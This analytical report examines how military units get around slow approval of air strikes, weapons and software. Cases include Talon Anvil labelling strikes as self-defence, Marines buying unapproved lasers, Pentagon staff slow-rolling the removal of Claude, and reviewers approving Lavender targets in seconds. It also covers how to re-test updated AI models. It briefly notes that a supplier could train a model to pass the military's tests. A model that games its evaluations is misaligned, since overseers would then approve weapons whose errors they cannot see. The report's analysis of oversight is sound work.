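The best-documented case is Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell run by soldiers from Delta Force, an elite US Army unit. It picked targets in the war against Islamic State from 2014 to 2019. Dave Philipps, who investigated the cell for the New York Times, estimates in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria* that it launched 80% or 90% of American strikes in the campaign, although the exact number is secret. About 20 people worked in three shifts, watching video from up to a dozen drones. Quay writes in *NYT*, a short summary of the reporting, that the highest-ranking enlisted Delta operator on duty, often a sergeant first class, could order air strikes.

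Before an ordinary strike, the cell had to watch the target for a certain time to check for civilians and signs of enemy activity. A commander called the target engagement authority then decided whether the strike complied with the rules, sometimes with a lawyer sitting alongside. Philipps says the process could take weeks for an important target but could also take minutes.

The cell could skip all of these steps and fire in self-defence if the enemy was about to kill American or allied troops. The exception is sensible, because soldiers could die while waiting for a legal review. But officials who worked with Talon Anvil say it called the vast majority of its strikes self-defence, even when the targets were far behind the front line.

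A targeting cell can avoid slow approval by choosing how it describes a target. Suppose a drone spots a truck carrying ammunition 50 km from the fighting. Describing it as a supply vehicle would require the commander's approval, but the cell could avoid that review by describing it, just as accurately, as a threat to the allied soldiers who will face that ammunition next week.

Philipps explains that the commander would too often "say no or wait". A faster commander would have ended the waits but might have said no just as often.

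One strike that Philipps describes is hard to blame on a short decision window, because the target was a building that would still have been there hours later. Before dawn one day in March 2017, the cell was looking for targets around Karama, a Syrian farming village that allied forces planned to enter a week later. It had intelligence that one building was a command centre, but the drone crew saw no movement and picked up no enemy radios or phones. The crew wanted to watch for a couple of hours. The cell, which had told everyone that it wanted to use up all its munitions that day, ordered a 500-pound bomb dropped immediately. The crew then counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured, including women and children. Philipps doesn't say how the cell labelled this strike.

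Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who helped write a 2018 report on civilian casualties, found that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly in each year that Talon Anvil operated. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that the rate reached ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. Fighting in crowded cities could explain part of the difference, though Lewis thought the rate was much higher than one would expect from an American unit. The figure covers strikes of every kind, so it doesn't show how much harm came from the false labels.

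Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread carelessness about civilians. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign in 2016 and 2017, blamed "the misfortunes of war" and pointed out that he had ordered the publication of monthly civilian casualty reports. The accusations come largely from anonymous officials, four of whom had dealt directly with the cell on hundreds of strikes. Two sources also said that its members often turned drone cameras away at key moments, which would mean that nobody can settle the dispute from the military's own footage.

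### Moving approval closer to the fighting

If slow approval caused the relabelling, then letting commanders nearby approve strikes should have reduced it. The US military did this in stages.

Until the winter of 2015–16, nearly every strike in Iraq and Syria that put civilians at risk needed formal approval from a four-star general in Tampa, Florida. Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016) reports that headquarters then gradually gave this authority to commanders in the region. It also delegated by type of target, so once it had seen enough requests to bomb oil trucks, for example, it might tell commanders they no longer needed to ask. Colonel Steve Warren, a military spokesman, said this would mean "a more rapid execution of strikes" but not more civilian casualties.

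In December 2016, a further change let Townsend delegate the approval of certain strikes to lower levels of command, according to The Cipher Brief. Those strikes had previously needed the signature of Townsend or another senior leader, according to The Washington Times (2017).

Delegation probably saved time, since a request that stays in Iraq doesn't have to wait for an answer from Florida, but Warren didn't say how much. Its effect on civilians is even harder to work out. Airwars, a monitoring group in London, estimated that American-led strikes killed as many as 1,062 civilians in August 2017, and Time describes a spike that began that March. But by March the fighting had reached the dense western half of Mosul, where Islamic State had spent two and a half years preparing its defences and many civilians were trapped. Townsend blamed these conditions. A new president had also taken office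 in January and given the Pentagon more freedom to act without asking him.

The military had changed its limits on civilian casualties along with its approval procedures. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that the earlier round of changes permitted up to ten civilian casualties in several targeting areas, whereas the previous rules allowed them only in very limited cases. Comparing strikes before and after the changes therefore measures the combined effect of faster approval and looser limits.

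For *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Azmat Khan (2021) obtained 1,311 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties and visited the sites of about a hundred strikes. The overwhelming majority of strikes in the campaign went through the faster, dynamic process, and the share that staff planned in advance shrank over time. Analysts sometimes relied on as little as 11 seconds of video to check for civilians.

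Slower strikes weren't reliably safer, though. At the sites Khan visited, the military had mistaken civilians for fighters just as often in strikes planned far in advance. In January 2017, a planned attack on a headquarters for foreign fighters killed 16 people in three civilian homes, while three Islamic State buildings down the street went untouched. So units that avoided the full process might sometimes have made the same mistakes if they had followed it.

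Delegation may have made the workaround legal without removing it. If delay had been the main problem, delegation should have led Talon Anvil to use the self-defence label less after 2016. But Fresh Air describes the cell sidestepping the rules more as the war went on. That counts against the idea that delegation solved the problem, although nobody has published yearly counts of self-defence strikes, and the cell's targets also changed.

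Delegation may well have legalized some strikes that units would once have had to label falsely. This has some value, because investigators can count and audit a strike that a unit honestly records as an attack. But it doesn't protect the people in the building unless the closer commander who now approves strikes checks as carefully as the distant one did.

The effect of a later relaxation in Afghanistan is also hard to interpret. The Diplomat's *With Relaxed Restrictions, More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan* (2020) cites a United Nations count of 546 civilian deaths from international air forces in 2019, the highest since 2008. The United States counted 97 deaths from its own strikes that year. Neither total shows whether each strike had become more dangerous or commanders were ordering more of them. In February 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Hegseth confirmed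 that commanders could again carry out air strikes without Washington approving each one.

### When the supplier has to agree

Relabelling works when the people who would object can't see what happened. Ukraine could hardly have disguised an American missile landing in Russia, so it had to get permission or use another weapon. American control over Ukrainian strikes is the closest military parallel to vendor sign-off, because the supplier kept a veto after handing over the weapon. The veto also covered British Storm Shadow missiles, because they contain American parts.

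In 2024 the United States replaced its ban on Ukraine firing American weapons into Russia with permission for certain areas. President Joe Biden first allowed such strikes to defend the city of Kharkiv. The Pentagon then said that Ukraine could also fire across other parts of the border wherever Russian forces were attacking it, as long as it acted in self-defence, according to ABC News' *Ukraine may fire US-provided missiles into Russia*. Ukraine could not fire the longer-range ATACMS missile into Russia until November, when Biden allowed it in and around the Kursk region, where about 10,000 North Korean troops had recently arrived, as OPB's *In a first, Biden allows Ukraine to strike Russia* (2024) reported. It is unclear whether American officials also checked individual targets inside these areas.

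In 2025 the Pentagon began requiring case-by-case approval for Ukrainian strikes in Russia with US long-range missiles. The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, designed the review procedure, which gave Hegseth the authority to block strikes. The War Zone's *Ukraine's Claimed ATACMS Strike In Russia Signals Major Shift In U.S. Policy* cites the Journal's reporting that Ukraine had fired no ATACMS into Russia since late spring and that the Pentagon had rejected at least one request. The last recorded ATACMS strike in Russia before that was on 14 January, in the final days of Biden's term.

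That autumn the authority moved from Hegseth to General Alexus Grynkewich, the top American commander in Europe. To Vima's *U.S. Lifts Key Restriction on Ukraine's Use of Western Long-Range Missiles* reports that Ukraine then hit an explosives plant in Bryansk with a Storm Shadow. President Donald Trump called the report of a policy change "fake news", according to UNITED24 Media's *US Lifts Key Restriction on Ukraine's Use of Long-Range Missiles*. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine strikes Russia with ATACMS for the first time* reported that Ukraine confirmed on 18 November that it had again used ATACMS against targets in Russia.

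Washington may have wanted more strikes, because Trump was pressing the Kremlin to negotiate at the time. It therefore doesn't follow that a general in Europe approves strikes faster than a busy defence secretary. If officials reject a request for political reasons, having someone else read it sooner doesn't make it acceptable.

Ukraine could get around the veto by using its own weapons. In early October 2024, when Ukraine was not yet allowed to fire ATACMS into Russia, it attacked a Russian depot with drones. It hit the same depot again in November, reportedly with ATACMS, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Russia Exchange Missile Fire After U.S. Shift*. American officials had argued that lifting the restriction would hardly matter because Ukrainian drones could already reach targets far behind the front.

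This is decent evidence that a customer will use another weapon if its supplier refuses. It is poor evidence about how customers respond to slow answers, because the depot was still there more than a month later and the answer in October was no. Ukraine would also have wanted long-range drones even if Washington had approved everything, so not every Ukrainian drone was a workaround.

An AI supplier should expect something similar. The Pentagon can't easily disguise which company's model it is using, but it can switch to another company, as it did for most of its classified AI work after falling out with Anthropic. That dispute, too, was about what the supplier would permit, not about delays in approval.

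### The restrictions that troops followed

In Afghanistan, strict limits on air power did not lead to widespread evasion. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, ordered leaders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. He acknowledged in the directive that this "entails risk to our troops".

Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, measured how many civilians McChrystal's force killed or wounded per combat incident, so that a drop in fighting wouldn't be mistaken for greater care. The rate fell from about four per 100 incidents to two. Joseph Felter had led an advisory team in the same command, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but the comparison is sensible. The rate began to fall in late May, when the command started to stress the problem, several weeks before the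 written directive, so soldiers were apparently responding to their leaders' priorities as well as to a rule.

Air support fell too. In August, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported a force spokesman's estimate that aircraft had fired in 30% to 40% of major clashes before the directive and in about 10% afterwards. The directive still let troops defend themselves, so if units had responded by calling every clash an emergency, aircraft would have kept firing as often.

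Some units suffered for complying. Felter and Shapiro describe a platoon of US Army Rangers that came under fire from a thick-walled compound and had one Ranger seriously wounded. Their own weapons couldn't stop the shooting, so they asked for a Hellfire missile from a helicopter overhead. Headquarters refused and told them to withdraw. Another Ranger commander said that his men obeyed the directive largely because they feared getting their whole task force shut down.

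The battle of Ganjgal shows how much harm slow approval can do. On 8 September 2009, insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers in a valley in Kunar province. The advisers repeatedly called for artillery and air support, but officers at a command post outside the valley delayed or refused it. Five Americans died, one of them later from his wounds, along with a number of Afghans. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the command post. The deaths therefore cannot all be blamed on McChrystal's directive, but it gave cautious officers a reason to hesitate.

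Nobody in the valley could get around that refusal, because someone else controlled the guns. But one adviser, Dakota Meyer, ignored a different refusal. President Barack Obama, who later awarded him the Medal of Honor, said Meyer asked four times for permission to go in and rescue his teammates, was refused each time, and went in anyway. Journalists have disputed parts of the official account of what he did there. If Obama's version is right, it's the clearest example of people ignoring an approver because they had run out of time.

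General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but forbade subordinate commanders to add their own restrictions. A rule that seems reasonable at headquarters can become much stricter if every level below adds a margin of safety, and soldiers in the field can't tell which restrictions headquarters set.

Ganjgal doesn't seem to have been typical. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* reports that the civilian deaths caused by the force had fallen by 69% by 2012. The adjusted rate of soldiers' deaths in firefights was also 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006. Much else changed in those six years, so the lower rate can't prove that the restrictions were harmless, but it makes it less likely that they led to many soldiers' deaths. However, a study for the military by Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis found the directives "less than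 ideally effective", in the words of Type Investigations' *Mass Casualty Attacks Afghan War* (2013).

### Was delay the reason?

Troops in Afghanistan stretched the self-defence exception. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (2019), by the lawyer Erica Gaston, draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and others. A French military lawyer told her that "troops in contact", the phrase for a unit under attack or immediate threat, was like a magic word for getting an air strike. A German commander said that aircraft had spotted a known bomb maker several days' drive from any international forces, and that the Americans he served with argued this was a clear case of hostile intent.

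Gaston doesn't blame slow approval for the growing reliance on self-defence. Insurgents hid among civilians and killed with roadside bombs, so soldiers could rarely tell who the enemy was until someone did something suspicious. The American rules also left a lot of room for interpretation. From 2005, an "imminent" threat did not have to be immediate, and some military lawyers took this to cover attacks that were weeks away. According to Gaston, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis for the Joint Staff, also links the growing reliance on self-defence to conditions in Afghanistan.

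The definition was so broad that it isn't obvious a unit was going around the approval process. An officer who called a distant bomb maker an imminent threat may have believed that the rules allowed it. Talon Anvil's strikes behind the front might have been an extreme case of a habit American forces had learned in earlier wars, rather than fraud. The officials who complained about the cell thought it had gone too far even by those standards.

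Sometimes the label provided legal authority that no approver could have given. In March 2016 American aircraft struck a training camp in Somalia and killed an estimated 150 fighters of the militant group al-Shabab. The usual legal basis for such strikes was the law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the Pentagon said it didn't cover these fighters and justified the attack as the defence of American and African Union troops. The Pentagon's acting general counsel called the strike the "last, best opportunity" to stop an imminent threat, so time pressure may have played a part. But faster approval wouldn't have brought the fighters under the 2001 law.

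Units can also create an emergency that allows them to fire. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer whom Gaston cites, describes "baited self-defense", in which forces draw insurgents out so that they are allowed to shoot them. Law & Crime recounts how a captain in Kandahar considered having Afghan commandos send a small group towards men in the hills to prove that they were hostile, as he believed. Jack Murphy, a former special forces soldier, said that ambiguous rules pushed troops into unnecessary risks like this to convince headquarters. The captain's problem was the standard of proof, so a quick refusal would have left him just as tempted.

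The best evidence that enforcement matters comes from comparing allies. Gaston (2017), in *When Looks Could Kill*, found that many European soldiers in Afghanistan held their fire because they feared prosecution at home, while American troops facing similar threats used self-defence much more freely. European law also defined self-defence more narrowly, so fear of punishment can't explain the whole difference. The caution also put soldiers at risk, and one British soldier told her that a narrow rule meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags".

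American strike cells had little reason to fear punishment. None of the assessments that Khan obtained included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, although the military judged 216 of the reports of civilian casualties to be credible. The command that had approved a strike was often responsible for examining it too. A Pentagon spokesman replied that an honest mistake made with the best available information isn't a reason to punish anyone. That's fair for honest mistakes, but the military almost never looked for other kinds, so it was unlikely to find many.

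Culture probably mattered too. Philipps says that members of Talon Anvil saw intelligence analysts and the specialists who advised them on limiting damage as a hindrance. Team members served in the cell for only about three months at a time, and colleagues could sometimes tell from a cluster of bad strikes that a new team had arrived. Quicker approval wouldn't have made those teams more experienced.

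Delay could still have made all of this worse. A soldier who waits an hour for permission has time to think of a way around it, and he can blame the wait rather than admit he disliked the answer. But the cases support refusals and weak enforcement as causes much more strongly. McChrystal's troops faced a stricter rule and sometimes a dangerous wait, yet most of them seem to have complied because their commanders were watching. Talon Anvil had very little oversight, although its process could finish in minutes.

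Civilian casualties are another reason to distrust the self-defence route. Human Rights Watch found that the vast majority of known civilian casualties from air strikes in Afghanistan came from unplanned attacks, often in support of troops in contact. Real emergencies are more dangerous for everyone nearby, so this doesn't prove that planning would have saved those people. But a unit that relabels a planned strike as an emergency is choosing the process with the worse record, usually without an emergency to justify it.

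### How to find out

The delegation of 2016 came close to being a useful experiment, because headquarters could hand over authority for one type of target at a time. Suppose it had delegated oil trucks in January and weapons stores in June, and that before January units called 40% of their strikes on each type self-defence. If the share for oil trucks had dropped to 15% by May while the share for weapons stores stayed at 40%, delegation would be the likely reason. (The dates and percentages are invented.)

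Researchers would then have to check how often the new approver refused requests, to separate the effect of speed from that of leniency. If local commanders refused as many comparable requests as Tampa had, but answered in ten minutes rather than three hours, the drop in relabelling would be due to speed. If they approved nearly everything, units might have stopped relabelling because they no longer got refusals. The limit on expected civilian deaths would also have to stay the same throughout, which it didn't in 2016.

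The military needs to test enforcement separately from faster approval. It could assign outside reviewers to check self-defence claims in randomly chosen units, without changing approval times. Because a unit may have mislabelled a strike as self-defence, the reviewers would look at how far the target was from friendly troops and whether those troops were under attack. If false claims fell sharply in the units under review, the armed forces could fix much of the problem without speeding up approval.

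Both tests would also have to count civilian casualties per strike, because false labels could fall without the strikes becoming less deadly for civilians.

That part may now be the hardest. The DoW Inspector General (2026) reported in May that Pentagon components had stopped funding the department's data platform on civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the people who worked on the subject. As a result, the department may fail to comply with its own civilian casualty policy, which federal law requires it to have. Approval records could still show the wait and the label, but someone else would have to find out who was in the building.

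## Do units go around slow review when they field weapons and software?

A unit can also act without approval long before it plans a strike, by buying, altering or installing something that reviewers haven't examined. A targeting cell may lose its target within minutes while it waits for approval, but a unit waiting for a weapons review can go a whole tour without equipment it needs, which gives it months to find a substitute.

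### Soldiers who alter their own weapons

In the US Army, a single legal office, the National Security Law Division, normally reviews every new weapon, and units may not field one before the review. If soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the old legal opinion lapses and the office must review it again.

Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough argue in their Lieber Institute article that this system "cannot possibly keep pace" with innovation at the front. McKee is the judge advocate for the Army's command in Europe and Africa, and Colclough teaches at West Point. They discuss a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognizing the tanks. Forces may need to update the software within hours. If the legal review takes weeks, the enemy will probably have moved on to another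 trick.

The article gives no figure for how long an Army review takes, and no example of American soldiers using a modified weapon without a review. McKee and Colclough offer a forecast that seems reasonable, extrapolating from Ukraine, where both sides constantly change their drones.

Their first remedy is to let a unit's own lawyer do a preliminary review, with higher levels giving final approval as the weapon matures. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft the review while soldiers are still experimenting. In combat, lower levels could approve more by themselves. The unit's lawyer can watch the weapon work, but also advises the commander who wants it and probably can't test an image model. The unit saves little time unless it may use the weapon while it waits for final approval, and in that case the preliminary review is the only one that happens before the weapon can hurt anyone.

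McKee and Colclough also suggest delegating some reviews to the lawyers of a regional command. Headquarters would review a basic drone once, and the region would review changes to it. The Army would lose its single standard, because lawyers in Europe might approve a change that lawyers in the Pacific reject. Small changes could also add up to a very different drone. A related idea is to define "substantial" changes more strictly, so that fewer need a review. This would save the most time, but it's the riskiest proposal, because nobody independent would examine a change that didn't count as substantial.

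The third remedy keeps the reviews at headquarters but adds a board to fast-track urgent cases, perhaps with AI to sort them. This would keep the Army's experts together, but the other cases would wait longer, as in a queue of targets, and software that sorted badly could delay an urgent case.

For retrained software, regional review looks like the best of these options, provided the region also has engineers who can test the new version. A lawyer can't tell from a description of an update whether it has made the weapon worse at recognizing ambulances.

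### The lasers that the Marines bought anyway

In one well-documented case, a unit acted before it had approval for a much simpler device, the laser dazzler, which shines a bright green light to warn drivers approaching a checkpoint. Marines in western Iraq made an urgent request for dazzlers in June 2005. They had only flares and smoke signals, and sometimes shot at civilians who didn't stop. A laser strong enough to dazzle someone can also blind them, so the dazzlers needed legal and safety reviews.

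The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Response to Nonlethal Laser Dazzler Urgent Request* (2011) traces the 15 months between the request's arrival at the Marine Corps' development command and the signing of a contract:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, choice of laser, legal and safety reviews | Late July 2005 to late February 2006 | 7 months |
| Dispute over which laser to buy | Late February to late June 2006 | 4 months |
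| Paperwork before final approval | July to mid-September 2006 | 2.5 months |
| Awarding the contract | Mid-September to 1 November 2006 | 1.5 months |

The lawyers and the Navy's laser safety board had finished reviewing one device, the Green Beam, by the end of February 2006. Then a new Marine force rotated into Iraq and wanted a different device, the Compact High Power Laser Dazzler. The two sides argued for four months without agreeing. Officials then had to submit the briefing for final approval three times, once because it left out the funding.

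On 10 November 2006, nine days after the Marine Corps ordered 400 Green Beams, the force in Iraq bought 28 of the other lasers from a trading company in Kuwait. The safety board had not approved them. The force's former deputy commander told the Department of Defense Inspector General that the official process had taken too long, and that the force thought its choice was better and cheaper. But the 28 lasers cost about $11,500 each, while the approved ones cost about $9,000. The force's chief of staff said he hadn't known about the order for 400.

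A higher Marine command stopped the use of the 28 lasers in December, and the force never fielded them. The safety board rejected that model in February 2007, according to The Seattle Times' *Marines' request for lasers morphs into 2-year battle* (2007). Lieutenant General James Mattis called the board "a bunch of smug, safe, stay-at-home" second-guessers. The Army and special forces were already using the same device, so Mattis had some reason to be annoyed. But when investigators examined the 28 lasers in 2009, nine didn't work and 16 lacked proper labels showing the distance at which the beam was dangerous.

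So a slow process did lead a unit to buy an unapproved weapon, but legal and safety review was not the main cause of the delay. The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the Marines could have had lasers six months earlier, and all of that delay came after the reviews. A faster review would have helped less than a general willing to settle the argument, or a way for the force to see that its lasers were on order. The Marine Corps later set up a website where units can track their requests. Its leaders denied that they had been slow and said the force had wanted a laser they couldn't legally deliver.

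People may have died because of the delay. Lieutenant Colonel Thaddeus Jankowski, of the Marines' Central Command, asked in an email obtained by The Seattle Times how many innocent Iraqis would have lived if the lasers had arrived by January 2006. But the safety concern was also justified. Stars and Stripes (2009) reported that a single Army support command in Iraq had recorded 45 laser injuries to soldiers since November 2008, two of them permanent. One of the permanently injured soldiers had shone a laser through a bulletproof window, and the reflection hit his eye.

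The 28 Marine lasers caused none of these injuries, and the Marines reported none from their approved model. The Army confiscated some unapproved lasers, so the Marines weren't the only ones who had them, but the figures don't show how many injuries involved unapproved lasers. Poor training explains at least some of the harm. Some soldiers used the lasers for signalling or routine traffic control, and a review of the device alone couldn't have prevented that.

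### What Ukraine, the United States and Britain shortened

A state can reduce the temptation to bypass review by making the official route faster. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how three countries have tried to buy AI faster.

| | What it shortened | What it kept | Time |
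|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Central purchasing. Units buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products | Reportedly, a legal and ethical review of products before they go on the market | No figure given |
| United States | Normal federal purchasing rules, for a drone programme called Replicator | Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | 18 to 24 months instead of several years |
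| Britain | The wait for a finished product. Forces get a basic version and improve it | Expert checks at the start, and a senior officer responsible for AI in each command | At most five years for equipment and three for digital projects |

The American and British times are targets for the whole purchase, not just its legal review. All three countries mainly shortened the purchasing and kept legal review, at least on paper. This makes sense because purchasing takes most of the time. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. A two-month legal review would hardly matter in a project like that, or even in a three-year software project, but it would matter a great deal to a Ukrainian unit whose drones Russia has just learned to jam.

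Even when a review is still required, reviewers may not have time to do it properly. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the Pentagon fits its legal, safety and ethical checks into the shorter schedule. They also found few details about Ukraine's review. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it wants to innovate quickly and so doesn't intend to regulate AI in defence.

Ukraine's market is still the most interesting model, because products are reviewed before any particular unit needs them. A commander who wants a better drone can choose one that reviewers have already examined. If the Marines in Iraq could have ordered from a list of approved lasers, they might have had one within weeks, though not necessarily the one they wanted. But soldiers can alter a drone after buying it, which brings back the problem McKee and Colclough describe.

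### Do staff use AI tools that nobody has approved?

Software is easier to get than a laser, since anyone with a credit card can subscribe to a chatbot. The military's approved tools have also lagged behind commercial ones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that two of the best-known chatbots joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, only on 31 August 2026.

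An anonymous US official describes the resulting frustration in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The official pays for Claude at home and says they can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, they can't build AI agents or connect the AI to an inbox.

The official's account is good evidence of a motive to bypass the approved tool, but poor evidence that anyone does. The official didn't say they had put government documents into Claude at home, and one person's experience can't show how common that would be. Still, a twelvefold difference in speed is a strong temptation. Anyone who did this would move military information onto a private computer, where the Pentagon's reviewers couldn't see how they used the AI. A rule against it would be easier to enforce if the approved tool were nearly as good as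 Claude.

### Removing a tool that people already used

On 6 March 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered officials to remove the company's products within 180 days, including a tool that many Pentagon staff relied on (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Officials had to start with critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and contractors had to certify that they had complied. A unit could ask for an exemption only for critical work with "no viable alternative", and had to submit a plan for reducing the risks.

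The order was hard to carry out because Claude had until recently been the only AI model allowed to run on classified systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. Palantir's Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software.

Some staff delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times (2026) that people were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others complied at once. One official explained that "no one wants to end their career over this". Some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

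Staff were mostly resisting a refusal, since they already had an approved tool and didn't want to lose it. But slow approval made the refusal more painful. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If staff believed that, they had good reason to keep Claude as long as possible. As with air strikes in Afghanistan, fear of punishment seems to have led many people to comply.

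The replacement went faster than Saunders expected. According to Vincent, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier. The 180-day deadline had passed on 2 September, so the department narrowly missed it unless exemptions covered the remaining work. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

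Seven months is less than half of Saunders' upper estimate. He may have been too pessimistic, or the other suppliers may have had a head start, since OpenAI had signed its classified deal before the order. Officials may also have tested the new models less, since Hegseth had told them in his January strategy to remove obstacles in testing. The first two explanations would suggest the Pentagon can approve software quickly when its leaders care about the deadline. The third would mean it met a political deadline by skipping part of the review. Michael's account doesn't show which explanation is right, because he described how much work had moved but not what testing was done.

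The new models behave differently from the old one. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, far faster than either. In March, a contractor had complained to Air Force Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael wanted the switch to look like a success, and the contractor preferred Claude, so neither is neutral. But if the models differ this much, a review of Maven with Claude provides fairly little information about Maven with Grok.

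### Why one review isn't enough

The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a supplier updates a model. Goussac and Boulanin explain that traditional testing assumes a finished product that responds the same way to the same conditions. Engineers can test one missile and expect the next one built to behave like it. An AI model is harder to test because engineers often can't explain how it reaches an answer, and trials reveal only some of the ways it can fail. If the supplier delivers the model as a continuously updated service, an update may soon replace the version that reviewers tested.

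Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that a system should get a new weapons review whenever it changes beyond a certain threshold. She doesn't say where the threshold should be. She wants government contracts to require suppliers to cooperate with repeated reviews and make any changes the reviews call for. Otherwise a government that discovers a problem might have to negotiate, or pay extra, to get it fixed.

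The Army's existing threshold, a substantial change in a weapon's intended use or expected effects, works better for hardware than for AI. Suppose that engineers retrain a drone to recognize tanks covered in tyres. Its purpose is still to attack tanks, and the warhead is the same, so a unit could argue that nothing substantial has changed. But the drone might now mistake a farm trailer full of tyres for a tank. A threshold for AI therefore has to depend on what the system does in tests as well as on what it is for. A military could use triggers like these:

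| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new job, such as proposing targets instead of summarizing reports | Full tests and legal review |
| A different underlying model | Full tests and legal review |
| Retraining, or a supplier's update | Standard tests, then a full review if any result is outside its limits |
| A new region or season | Tests with local images, then a full review if any result is outside its limits |
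| A change to the screen layout only | A check that operators still understand the display |

Standard tests would save a lot of time. Suppose that a supplier updates its model every month and that a full review takes 45 days (both figures are invented). Fully reviewing a year's 12 updates would take one team 540 days, so it could not keep up. If every update took a one-day test and only three then needed the full review, the team would need 147 days. The nine updates cleared by the test would meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new commercial models, but the other three would miss it, and forces would have to keep using the old version in the meantime.

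The limits have to cover each kind of mistake separately. In a test with 10,000 pictures, 100 of them of ambulances, an update might cut total mistakes from 600 to 400 but raise mistakes about ambulances from one to ten. A limit on total mistakes would let this update through.

Finding rare mistakes also takes many pictures. As a rule of thumb, if a model makes no mistakes on a random sample of pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of pictures (with 95% confidence). A model with a perfect score on 300 pictures of ambulances could therefore still have an error rate of 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes a perfect score on 3,000 pictures, taken in conditions like those where the military will use the weapon. Collecting the pictures may take much longer than running the test, so the military should start before it needs them. It should also keep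 them from the supplier, who could otherwise train the model to pass the test.

Testers should compare each update with the version that the lawyers reviewed, not only with the previous one. If the rules allow each update to raise the error rate by up to half a percentage point, ten updates that each add 0.4 points would raise it by four points without triggering a review.

Suppliers could do some of this work before delivery. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates and testing methods, so that companies can design for them from the start. The military would still need to run its own tests, because suppliers have an interest in passing. The military also needs to know when an update has arrived, and the president's June order helps by requiring suppliers to get approval for material changes.

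None of this would make a full review fast enough for the tanks with tyres. While the lawyers and engineers worked, the unit could keep using the old software. It would miss some tanks, and soldiers might die as a result, but farmers would face no new danger. Alternatively, the unit could use the retrained version immediately, provided a person approved every target until the review was finished.

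## Is a fast human check still a check?

If a drone mistakes a farm trailer for a tank, human approval protects the farmer only if the reviewer would notice the mistake. An army can speed up approval by asking its reviewers to do less, and its records will still show that a human approved each strike.

For an approval to count as a check, the reviewer has to be able to do four things:

1. See the grounds for the proposal, such as the image or the intercepted call, and not only a label.
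2. Notice an error, which takes time, skill and something to compare the proposal with.
3. Say no.
4. Change the outcome, which means that the refusal arrives in time and somebody acts on it.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) derive a similar list from control theory. They argue that staying in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and that too little reaction time can break that loop.

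Losing any one of the four abilities makes the check worthless. Americans for Responsible Innovation imagines a naval officer whose screen shows an enemy attack boat with a 94% confidence score. She has time to read the score but not to ask what the other 6% could be, so she authorizes the strike. Giving her more authority to refuse wouldn't help, because she has no reason to refuse.

### Twenty seconds per target

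The best-known account of a very fast check concerns Lavender, one of the systems Israel has used to propose targets in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 magazine, Abraham (2024) reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. Progressive Hub notes that the account rests on six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI-generated targets. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why someone was on them or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). Another told +972 that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds", Common Dreams reports.

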